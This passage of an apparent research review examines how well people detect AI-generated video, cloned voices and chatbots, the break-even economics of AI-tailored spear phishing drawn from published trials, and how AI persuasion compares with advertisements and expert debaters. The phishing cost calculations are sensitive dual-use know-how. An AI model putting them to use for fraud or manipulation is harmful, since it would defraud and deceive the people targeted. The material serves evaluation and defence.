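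Testing people is slow, but a public quality ranking may not be a reliable substitute, because the top-rated generator is not necessarily the hardest to spot. Shykula and colleagues list ratings from August 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each generator gains or loses points according to whether viewers prefer its clip to a rival's. The table includes the text-to-video ratings but not the image-to-video ones.

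| Generator (text-to-video) | Elo rating | Clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 76.5% | 1.43 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 42.7% | 0.52 |

The highest-rated generator, Grok, was the easiest to spot, and the lowest-rated, HunyuanVideo, was the hardest. The 205-point gap between them means that viewers would prefer Grok's clip about three times in four, but in the detection test they recognised Grok's clips as fake far more often. This may be because viewers reward sharp, striking footage, while a genuine webcam recording looks dull, but the study did not test that explanation.

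Seven generators are too few to show that better-rated ones are easier to spot in general. The comparison is also not perfectly even, because the four commercial generators (Grok, Veo, Kling and Wan 2.6) made no clips of official statements. But the table does show that a general quality score can miss this threshold. Someone watching the top of the ranking would have overlooked LTX, which was 100 points below the leader, and the ranking did not cover the method that fooled people most.

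### Other scenes, and video with sound

Results from one kind of video may not apply to another. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, history and film scenes, half of them real. Participants called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, compared with 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted clips (real videos that AI extended beyond their edges) and 43% of the text-to-video clips. The d′ values, which measure how well participants distinguished each kind of AI clip from real ones, were about 1.17, 0.33 and 0.18, respectively.

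Image-to-video was therefore the easiest technique to spot in this study, but it produced the hardest clips to spot in DF26, even though both sets came from Lightricks models. The later model may be better, or people talking may be easier to fake than the scenes in the earlier study. Sarfraz and colleagues also used only six clips and one model for each technique, so their figures reflect those clips as much as the techniques. An evaluator can't assume a technique is safe because people spotted it in an earlier test.

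*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of ordinary footage, with 973 American adults. Participants watched silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking, some of which were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They labelled 62.5% of clips correctly, with an average d′ of 0.66. Individual scores ran from 22% to 100%, but much of that spread is due to luck rather than differences in ability. Each person saw only 18 clips, so even people of identical ability would have had scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 14 observed.

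*Reality Perception Gap* (2026) reports a lower result for AI-manipulated video. Its 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists recognised 44.5% of the fakes and 66.9% of the real clips. Although they recognised fewer than half of the fakes, d′ is slightly positive, at about 0.30.

All of these clips were silent. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) used videos of public figures with the sound on, most of them under a minute long. Its 195 participants, aged 21 to 40, identified 282 of 390 deepfakes and mistook 82 of 390 real videos for fakes, for a d′ of about 1.40. Sound and the greater length may both have helped, since they give viewers more to check. But the fakes, taken from sites such as YouTube, were face swaps, lip-syncing and similar manipulations, which may be easier to spot than the output of the newest generators. A fair test of sound would show the same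 clips to two groups, with the sound on for only one.

The evidence for still images is mixed. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes one study in which people identified AI-made artworks with moderate accuracy, and a large cross-country study of images, audio and text in which participants often did no better than chance.

### Voices and conversations

Two figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, have the same problem as raw accuracy on fakes. Listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases, as mentioned earlier, and people judged OpenAI's GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation. Neither figure means much without knowing how often people accept real voices and real humans as real.

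That baseline exists for voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 58.6% of listeners accepted every pair of real recordings of one speaker as the same person, but only 26.6% accepted every pair that included a clone. A separate group of 300 listeners, asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated, were right about 67.4% of real voices and 60.8% of clones, for a d′ of about 0.73. Listeners did better with longer and unscripted recordings. The average clip lasted only about five seconds, so people might do better on a longer phone call.

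For text, the Report gives a figure of 77% for GPT-4o but doesn't say how often people judged text by real people to be human. Without that rate, the 77% could mean that people still had some ability to tell the two apart, had none, or judged the model to be human more often than they did real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants judged the older model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human only 67% of the time. Together those rates give a d′ of about 0.34, which means participants had a slight ability to tell the two apart that the 54% alone would not show.

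In a three-party test, each judge chats with a person and an AI system at the same time and has to say which is the human, so 50% means judges can't tell them apart. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%, which was not significantly different from the humans. Here again, showing that the two are equal would require an equivalence test. GPT-4o, the baseline, reached only 21%, compared with 77% in the other experiment, which suggests that instructions and set-up can matter as much as the model.

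The GPT-4.5 result corresponds to a negative d′. Judges chose the model as the human so consistently that they evidently noticed a difference between it and the person, but they misinterpreted that difference. A d′ far below zero might therefore be less stable than one at zero, because people who learn what the difference means could start using it correctly.

Voice systems have lagged behind text systems at passing as human. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded spoken conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between volunteers and nine voice systems, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 people by September 2025. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese, so d′ was about 1 or more even for the best system. The systems followed the conversation nearly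 as well as people did. Listeners could recognize them by their regular rhythm, weak emotion and lack of hesitations, all of which developers may well have improved since.

Live interaction also still seems to help people tell fake from real. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants in live group chats generally told AI systems from humans with fairly high accuracy. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), Barrington, Bohacek and Farid put 200 people on video calls with AI-generated characters without telling them beforehand. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and 1% said they never had. The characters took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second for people talking face to face, but participants mentioned odd movements and voices more often than delays.

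The video-call result probably overstates how well people would do at spotting an AI. Participants were asked how long they took to realise they were talking to an AI, which gives the answer away. None of them talked to a real person, so we don't know how many would have mistaken a human on a bad connection for an AI. The characters were also generic, whereas a fraudster would impersonate a specific person.

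### People the viewer knows

The scam calls in the earlier example depend on a voice the victim knows well, but nearly all of these studies used strangers' voices. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a small exception. Seventeen Mandarin speakers heard pairs of sentences, some in strangers' voices and some in acquaintances' voices, and said whether the same person had spoken both. When both recordings were real, they answered correctly for 91.7% of pairs. When one recording was real and the other was an AI version of the same speaker, they answered "same person" 85.1% of the time.

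Familiarity made no significant difference to accuracy, but with 17 listeners and two familiar speakers, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Listeners did respond faster to familiar voices and gave their pairs lower similarity scores, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign of more precise listening. The familiar speakers were also acquaintances rather than close family, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the hope that a parent would catch a clone that fools strangers.

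In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed people silent clips that included older deepfakes of celebrities and genuine footage of look-alikes. Viewers identified about 95% of the look-alikes but accepted 31.9% of the deepfakes of familiar people as real. Knowing a face protected them less against deepfakes than against look-alikes.

### What the laboratory leaves out

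In most of these tests, about half of the material is fake, but outside the laboratory the share may be tiny. Suppose 1 clip in 100 is fake and people answer as they did in DF26. Out of 10,000 clips, they would call 53 of the 100 fake ones fake, along with 2,376 of the 9,900 real ones. About 98% of the clips they called fake would be real.

People can't live like that, so in daily life they presumably call far fewer clips fake, and therefore catch far fewer fakes. With a d′ of 0.77, viewers who wrongly reject only 1% of real clips will catch about 6% of the fakes. With a d′ of 1.43, the figure for Grok Imagine, they will catch 18%. To catch three-quarters of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 3.

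This means that looking carefully can stop being a useful defence long before d′ reaches zero. How high d′ needs to be depends on how many false alarms the setting allows. A bank employee who phones customers back about suspicious requests may be able to check one genuine request in four, but a grandmother can't hang up on one in four genuine calls from her family. It therefore makes sense to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first, then use d′ to work out how many fakes people would catch at that rate. The calculation assumes the two equal bell curves, so a test with confidence ratings, which show how people behave at several cut-offs, would be better than a single pair of percentages.

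Whether people spot a fake also depends on how much attention they pay. Participants in a detection test know that some of the material is fake and have nothing else to do, while someone scrolling through videos may never wonder whether they are real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2022 experiment in which people identified 10.7% of AI-generated videos without a warning label and 21.6% with one.

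Context mostly helps people tell fake from real. Someone watching a silent five-second clip has no source or history to go on and can't ask questions, whereas someone on a call can ask about something only the real relative would know. Chen and Goh found that people who combined what they knew about a speaker or event with what they saw and heard tended to be better at recognising real videos. Combining cues did not significantly help them recognise deepfakes, possibly because a fake can show a public figure saying something plausible.

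Practice helps a little in some settings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online listening game that told players after each clip whether they had been right. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, with no further gain after about 20. Some of the improvement may come from weaker players dropping out. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not improve their answers. Some cues that people trust also mislead them. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners often mistook expressive AI voices for human ones and restrained human voices for AI.

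### Growing doubt about real recordings

Convincing fakes can do harm even when they fool nobody. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the "liar's dividend", in which people accused of genuine misconduct dismiss authentic evidence as AI-generated. This works only if the public is ready to doubt real recordings.

The best evidence that such doubt is growing comes from Müller and Choong, who compared 1,768 listeners with 472 from a similar study in 2021. The share of fake speech that listeners caught hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the share of real speech they accepted as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical and are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

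The first half of that conclusion seems right, but d′ also fell, from about 1.21 to 0.92. If listeners had only grown more suspicious, the group that rejected 35.9% of real speech would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but it caught 71%. So the newer fakes were also harder to tell from real speech, which raw accuracy didn't show because listeners had become more suspicious. It is uncertain how much of either change reflects the listeners, because the two studies used different recordings and people chose whether to play.

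The evidence of general doubt is weaker for video. Sarfraz and colleagues report that their participants tended to assume clips were synthetic, and the participants called 52% of real nature footage AI-generated. Across all clips, however, they answered "AI" only about 47% of the time, although half of the clips were AI-generated. In DF26, people answered "fake" about 38% of the time, although half of the set was fake. Xue and colleagues found almost no leaning either way. In their study, people who were overconfident in individual judgments were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them, which looks more like misplaced trust than doubt.

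These experiments measure whether people doubt a recording when a researcher asks them to look for fakes, and being asked may cause some of the doubt. None of them tests the liar's dividend itself. A direct test would show everyone the same genuine recording of misconduct, let some of them hear the accused person call it a deepfake, and compare how many in each group still believed the recording. It would also need a group that hears an ordinary denial with no mention of AI, because some of the public believed such denials long before deepfakes existed.

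## Calculating when tailored phishing becomes profitable

Fakes that people can't detect will still do little harm if using them loses money. Phishing is a good test case because it has a cheap form and an expensive one. In generic phishing, the sender sends the same text to thousands of people. In tailored phishing, or spear phishing, the sender researches each recipient and writes a message based on what they find. Tailored messages fool a larger share of recipients, but the research and writing can take a person half an hour per target, and most targets would bring in too little money to justify that work.

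### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt on one person succeeds, *v* the amount the attacker collects if it does, and *c* the cost of the attempt, which the attacker pays either way. The attempt makes money on average when

p × v > c

The break-even value is the smallest *v* that makes an attempt worthwhile. Dividing both sides by *p* gives

break-even value = c / p

If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds one time in 100, the break-even value is $500. An attacker who could take only $300 from someone would lose money on average, even though the attempt would sometimes work. Halving the cost or doubling the chance of success would lower the break-even value to $250.

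In 2010, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used this kind of reasoning to explain why so few internet users seemed to become victims when so many neglected basic security. Herley's paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each target. Generic phishing is scalable because its rewards grow in proportion to the number of targets while its costs grow more slowly. It therefore makes sense to "attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. An attacker who works on each target separately reaches far fewer people and needs victims worth more than average. Their value also has to be visible in advance and concentrated in a few people.

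*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, likewise argues that many attacks are technically possible but make no economic sense. The cost of research has therefore given some protection to people whom nobody bothered to research, and language models reduce that cost.

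Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply a similar model to AI:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack

Attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and putting little effort into each of millions. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let them tailor attacks to each of those millions. The models' mistakes need not prevent this, because if 10% of attempts fail when the model invents something, the attacker loses only about 10% of the income.

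Carlini and colleagues calculated their break-even figures for searching stolen email, not for phishing. They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and card numbers, using both conventional software and language models. The conventional search cost $1.50. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 but found about twice as many passwords. The extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than $0.40 or a card number more than $4.48, assuming that removing false matches costs nothing. They warn that these figures probably don't apply to modern email, since people now email passwords less often.

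Another of their experiments shows that an attack with a low cost per attempt can still lose money if it very rarely succeeds. A model searched a million images from the web at about one cent each, and 12 contained real, sensitive financial information. Each of those 12 images would have to be worth about $830 ($0.01 ÷ 0.000012) to break even. Prices can fall quickly, though. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini searched for passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at launch, for about a hundredth of the price.

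### What a hundredfold fall in cost does

The effect of such a fall depends on how much potential victims differ in value. In two invented towns, an attack succeeds 1% of the time, whoever the target is. The cost per target falls from $50 to $0.50, so the break-even value falls from $5,000 to $50.

In the mixed town, attackers could take anything from $10 to $100,000 from a victim. Equal numbers of people fall between $10 and $100, between $100 and $1,000, and so on, with values spread evenly on that scale. In the uniform town, nearly everyone is worth about $200 (values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20). If *N* is the number of people and *S(x)* is the share of them worth more than *x*, then

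number of profitable targets = N × S(c / p)

| Cost per target | Break-even value | Profitable targets, mixed town | Profitable targets, uniform town |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $5,000 | 33% | 0% |
| $10.00 | $1,000 | 50% | 0% |
| $5.00 | $500 | 58% | 0% |
| $2.50 | $250 | 65% | 1% |
| $2.00 | $200 | 67% | 50% |
| $1.50 | $150 | 71% | 99% |
| $0.50 | $50 | 83% | 100% |

In the mixed town, each halving of the cost makes about another 7.5% of the population worth attacking, so there is no sudden jump. In the uniform town, hardly anyone becomes worth attacking as the cost falls from $50 to $2.50, but nearly everybody does when it falls by another dollar. Whether there is a threshold therefore depends on how much victims' values vary.

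An evaluator can estimate how close a threshold is by calculating the effect of a further 10% cut in cost. When the cost is $2.20, such a cut would raise the share of profitable targets from 16% to 54% in the uniform town, but by only about one percentage point in the mixed town.

Real populations probably lie between the two towns. People's savings vary enormously, but what a thief can take may vary less. For example, if a bank limits transfers to $1,000 a day, a thief who has only a day before the victim notices could take about the same amount from many customers with very different balances.

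The table also assumes that attackers can see what each person is worth. If they can't, they have to go by the average, which is about $10,900 in the mixed town because of its richest residents. Attacking people at random would then be profitable only if it cost less than $109 per target. So a varied population can also have a sharp threshold if its members all look alike to the attacker. AI that researches targets cheaply could also change this by helping attackers see who is worth more.

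### What the trials counted as success

In the break-even rule, *p* is the chance that the attacker gets paid. The main human trials measured clicks, information typed into a web page, or opinions instead, because researchers can't ethically steal from participants.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 101 people, who were recruited in and around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. The share who clicked a link was 12% for a generic email adapted from spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. The figures 54% and 12% are widely repeated. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 56 studies, cites the same two figures from industry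 reports as the click rates of AI-enabled and traditional phishing campaigns.

These results are for 2024 models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates. The groups were small, with clicks from 3 of 26 people for the generic email, 13 of 24 for the experts' email and 14 of 26 for the AI emails. That is enough to show that the AI emails beat the generic one, but not that AI equalled the experts, because the margin of error on the difference between them is about 28 percentage points either way. The tasks also differed, since the experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person.

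In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested tailoring on a much larger scale, with 7,741 employees of a German university. Success again meant a click. Their system searched the web for each email address and used small, freely available models to write the messages. Staff clicked on 10.0% of these, compared with about 4% of generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them, and 24.2% of emails that a researcher had spent seven minutes each tailoring by hand. Only 99 people received the hand-tailored emails, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, but even the low end is above the rate for the AI-tailored emails.

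Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring nearly triples the click rate. Part of that gap comes from comparing different people, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the search had found nothing. Among staff with some public information, the click rate for generic emails averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups, so tailoring probably came closer to doubling the rate for similar recipients. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of the AI-tailored emails, compared with more than 12% for everyone else, possibly because the models strayed from the facts when given more information.

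These click rates are far below those of the 2024 trial. The university trains its staff regularly and had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming. Stronger models might also have drawn more clicks. An evaluator can't take a click rate from one setting and use it as *p* in another.

A third trial measured how many people entered information on the page that opened, as well as how many clicked. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent emails to 9,129 employees of a large public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, without tailoring them to individuals. With the AI's emails, 12.2% of recipients clicked and 5.4% entered information, compared with 10.9% and 4.8% for the professional's, and chance could plausibly explain both differences.

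The supposed sender affected clicks much more than the writer did. About 21% of recipients clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, and about 5% when it seemed to be a job offer from a colleague they didn't know. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email went on to enter information, but fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer did.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), 70 people rated how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Emails that AI had written from other people's public Instagram posts scored 2.75, ordinary business emails about 3, and real phishing emails 4.44. Success here meant a low suspicion rating from someone who was not the target. The real phishing emails came from a database of reports, so presumably a person or filter had already caught them, which makes the comparison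 easier for the AI.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers messages that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Participants knew that all of the messages were simulated phishing, and the study measured success only by how convincing they rated each one, from 0 to 100, and what they said they would do with it. When the model knew only the workplace, the average rating was 56.6, and participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When it also knew the person's name, duties, a colleague and a shared project, the figures were 64.3 and 43.0%.

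Wrong details made messages less convincing. One participant distrusted a request for lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Since participants supplied their own details, the study leaves out the errors that an automated search would add. In the 2024 trial, the AI tool profiled the wrong person 4% of the time.

All of these results overstate *p*, perhaps greatly. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) points out that a click alone often isn't enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. In the two university trials, the researchers also arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filters. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, only about 5% of phishing attempts normally got past the filters. If the same share of the trial emails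 had got through, their success rate would have been a twentieth of what was measured.

But it may not apply to tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues tested a commercial filter on 3,949 of their emails, and it flagged one. Getting past filters could therefore be worth more to attackers than the extra clicks. The advantage might not last through a long campaign, since filters can learn to spot repeated features such as the sender's name.

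### From a click to a break-even value

Heiding and colleagues turned their click rates into an economic model by splitting *p* into the chance of a click and the chance *q* that a click leads to money. They found no credible estimate of *q* for phishing, so they borrowed one from online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the payoff from a successful attack, and priced the attacker's time at the average wage in Russia ($5.47 an hour) or the United States ($34.55).

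With the Russian wage, half an hour of expert work plus a cent for sending comes to $2.75 per target. Dividing that by 0.542 × 0.0235, the chance of a click times the chance that a click pays, gives a break-even payoff of about $216. The estimate for AI is one minute of human time plus five cents for computing and sending, or $0.14 per target, which gives a break-even payoff of about $11. The assumed payoff of $136 lies between the two, so in this model tailored phishing is profitable with AI but not by hand.

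The result depends heavily on *q*. At the highest marketing figure, 7.9%, the experts would already make a profit at the Russian wage, while at the lowest, 0.6%, even the AI would lose money at the American wage. An attacker who builds the tool also has to recover the development cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. In the middle case, at the Russian wage, recovering it takes about 10,200 targets.

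The model also assumes that the experts spend half an hour on each recipient, although in the trial they sent one email to the whole group. Divided among 24 people, half an hour is just over a minute each, which would put the experts' break-even value at about $10, slightly below the AI's. Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect a shared email to work less well in a larger, more varied group, so the AI's advantage depends on how varied the targets are. The model also assumes that each generic email takes 15 minutes, which would make mass phishing unprofitable nearly everywhere.

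Figures from Czybik and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. The researchers spent about $120, mostly on computing, to generate 4,010 tailored emails, which is just under three cents each. The table adds one cent per email for sending, a figure from Heiding and colleagues, and uses the Russian wage for human time. It treats the cost of writing a generic email as negligible because one text serves everybody.

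| Kind of email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 4.1% | $0.24 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.04 | 10.0% | $0.40 |
| Tailored by hand | $0.65 | 24.2% | $2.68 |

AI is well past cost parity with hand tailoring on this measure, since a click from an AI-tailored email costs about a seventh as much. Generic emails are the cheapest way to get a click, but an attacker with a limited list of addresses will care more about the cost of additional clicks. Replacing 100 generic emails with AI-tailored ones costs $3 more and brings about six more clicks, at roughly $0.50 each. Replacing the AI-tailored emails with hand-tailored ones costs another $61 and brings 14 more clicks, at about $4.30 each. A click is worth $3.20 in Heiding and colleagues' middle case (2.35% of $136). On these numbers, it pays to switch from generic to AI-tailored emails, but not from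 AI-tailored to hand-tailored ones.

### Costs that remain after automation

Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profits are therefore probably too high. Two kinds of cost are missing. The attacker may have to deal with everyone who responds, at a cost *h* per response, and has to collect and move the money from each successful attack, at a cost *k*. If *a* is the chance of a response, the rule becomes

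break-even value = c / (a × q) + h / q + k

Suppose, for illustration, that handling each response takes $1 of work and moving the money costs $50 per victim. In the middle case, this adds $43 for responses and $50 for moving the money, which raises the break-even value from $11 to about $104 for AI and from $216 to about $309 for experts. AI then lowers the break-even value by two-thirds, compared with 95% in the simpler calculation. If AI messages were free, it would fall only from $104 to $93.

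AI may well reduce *h*, because software can answer replies. Moving stolen money is harder to automate. Thieves need bank accounts that can't be traced to them, and they often get these by recruiting people, known as money mules, to lend their own. Banks can freeze a transfer, and the account holder may be arrested. Better writing doesn't remove these obstacles or give the attacker a trusted position to write from. For the supervisor emails in their trial, Bethany and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into an account inside the university.

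When messages become cheap, these remaining steps limit how many victims lose money. If a gang steals 15 usable passwords a month and has enough accounts to move money from 20 victims, using AI to steal 500 passwords raises the number of victims who lose money only from 15 to 20. Other gangs will be in the same position and compete for accounts, so the price of moving money should rise, which raises *k* and therefore the break-even value.

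An evaluator could track the cost of phishing messages and the fees criminals pay to move money. If messages became cheaper while the fees rose, that would suggest that the limit on phishing had shifted to moving money. There would be more reason to worry if the fees stayed low while messages became cheaper. It would also be worrying if criminals found a form of payment that needs no borrowed accounts, because that could quickly remove the limit.

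Defenders can use the same calculation. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that studying how attackers choose targets and make money opens up new options for defence. In the illustration above, adding one cent to the cost of each message raises the break-even value by only about $0.80. Halving *q* raises it from $104 to $157, which is more than the $136 payoff, so the attack stops being profitable. Czybik and colleagues recommend a second login check on all important services, which could do this because a stolen password would no longer be enough by itself.

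### Cheaper messages or better ones

Researchers differ on whether AI helps phishers mainly by making messages cheaper or by making them better. Carlini and colleagues emphasise cost. In 2025 they judged language models worse than human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws, but expected them to make attacks affordable that no expert would have had time for. In Heiding and colleagues' model, full automation is always more profitable than AI with human corrections, because the time saved outweighs the slightly lower click rate. Cost also had more room to fall than click rates had to rise. Researching and writing one email by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes, worth roughly $3 at the Russian wage, and their AI did it for four cents. That is about a 75-fold reduction, whereas better messages could raise a 12% click rate at most about eightfold, to 100%.

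The argument for focusing on quality is that generic phishing already costs almost nothing to send, so AI can make it more convincing but hardly any cheaper. Czybik and colleagues take the 24.2% for hand-tailored emails as a sign of how much AI could still improve, and expect the threat to grow substantially if models reach that level.

However, a more convincing message isn't always more profitable. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) points out that attackers waste time on false positives, people who reply but never pay. An obviously dubious opening puts off most of these people, so the replies come mainly from the few who are likely to pay. Suppose a more convincing email doubles the response rate, but none of the additional people pay. Then *q* halves, *a* × *q* stays the same, and *h* / *q* doubles, so the break-even value rises. If AI can handle replies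 for a few cents each, false positives matter less, which would make it worthwhile to send more convincing opening messages.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from comparing AI phishing with different alternatives. It is cheaper than hand-tailored phishing and, in Czybik and colleagues' trial, less effective. It costs slightly more than generic phishing and is more effective. When an attack loses money, a fall in cost can make it profitable. Once an attack is far above the break-even point, cost makes little difference, but a rise in the success rate increases the attacker's profit and the harm almost in proportion.

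At four cents per email and a 10% click rate, the message adds only about $17 to the break-even value in the middle case. Cheaper emails would therefore lower that value very little, and the next threshold is more likely to involve what happens after the click. The data on that stage are also the weakest. Heiding and colleagues' low and high values for *q* differ by a factor of 13, and both come from legitimate industries. They list measuring what follows a click as future work. An evaluator would learn more from a simulation that followed consenting participants from the first message to a fake payment than from another count of clicks.

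## Comparing AI persuasion with human persuaders and advertising

In phishing, the remaining obstacles mostly come after the victim responds. Political persuasion has its main obstacle earlier, because few people ever enter a conversation that might change their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a two-step model from the political scientist John Zaller, in which voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. The first step is exposure, which means getting a person to see a message or enter a conversation. Both steps affect the price of changing a mind:

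cost per person persuaded = cost of exposure per person ÷ share of exposed people who change their view

If it costs $2 to get someone into a conversation and 4% of those people change their view, each person persuaded costs $50.

Warnings about AI persuasion often fail to distinguish three thresholds. AI may persuade as well as a person once a conversation has begun, it may cost less per person persuaded, or it may reach enough people to matter. Passing one threshold doesn't imply passing the others. A chatbot that convinced half of the people it talked to would hardly affect a national election if it talked to only 200 people.

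The experiments also measure persuasion in two ways. Some measure the increase in the share of people who support a policy, which is the number the formula uses. Others measure the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. That change can't go into the formula, because a ten-point shift could mean that everyone agreed slightly more and nobody changed sides.

### From a tie with advertisements to a lead over debaters

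In the first of two experiments, in December 2024, Chen and colleagues tried to persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each method raised support by about 13 percentage points when measured immediately, and by about 5 points when measured again five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human.

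The second experiment compared a newer model with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. Both raised support by almost the same amount, but the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement. Across both experiments, with 10,417 participants, AI roughly matched campaign advertising but did not beat it.

By August 2025, chatbots were outperforming the advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 participants. On the same college-fees question, four newer chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The chatbots also led on the minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 points compared with about 5.9. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement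 with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

The 2026 study attributes the gain to more capable models, but some of it may have come from new instructions and longer replies. In 2025 the chatbots followed advice written for canvassers, such as listening actively and building rapport, and wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation. In August 2025 the researchers told them either just to persuade or to rely on information, and they wrote 614 words.

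An advertisement can't respond to its reader, so a fairer test of the first threshold compares AI with people persuading in live conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study run by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

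| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI as sparring partner | 9.7 | 4.1 |

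The debaters included four world champions, and the best performer in each expert group won £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each individual in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

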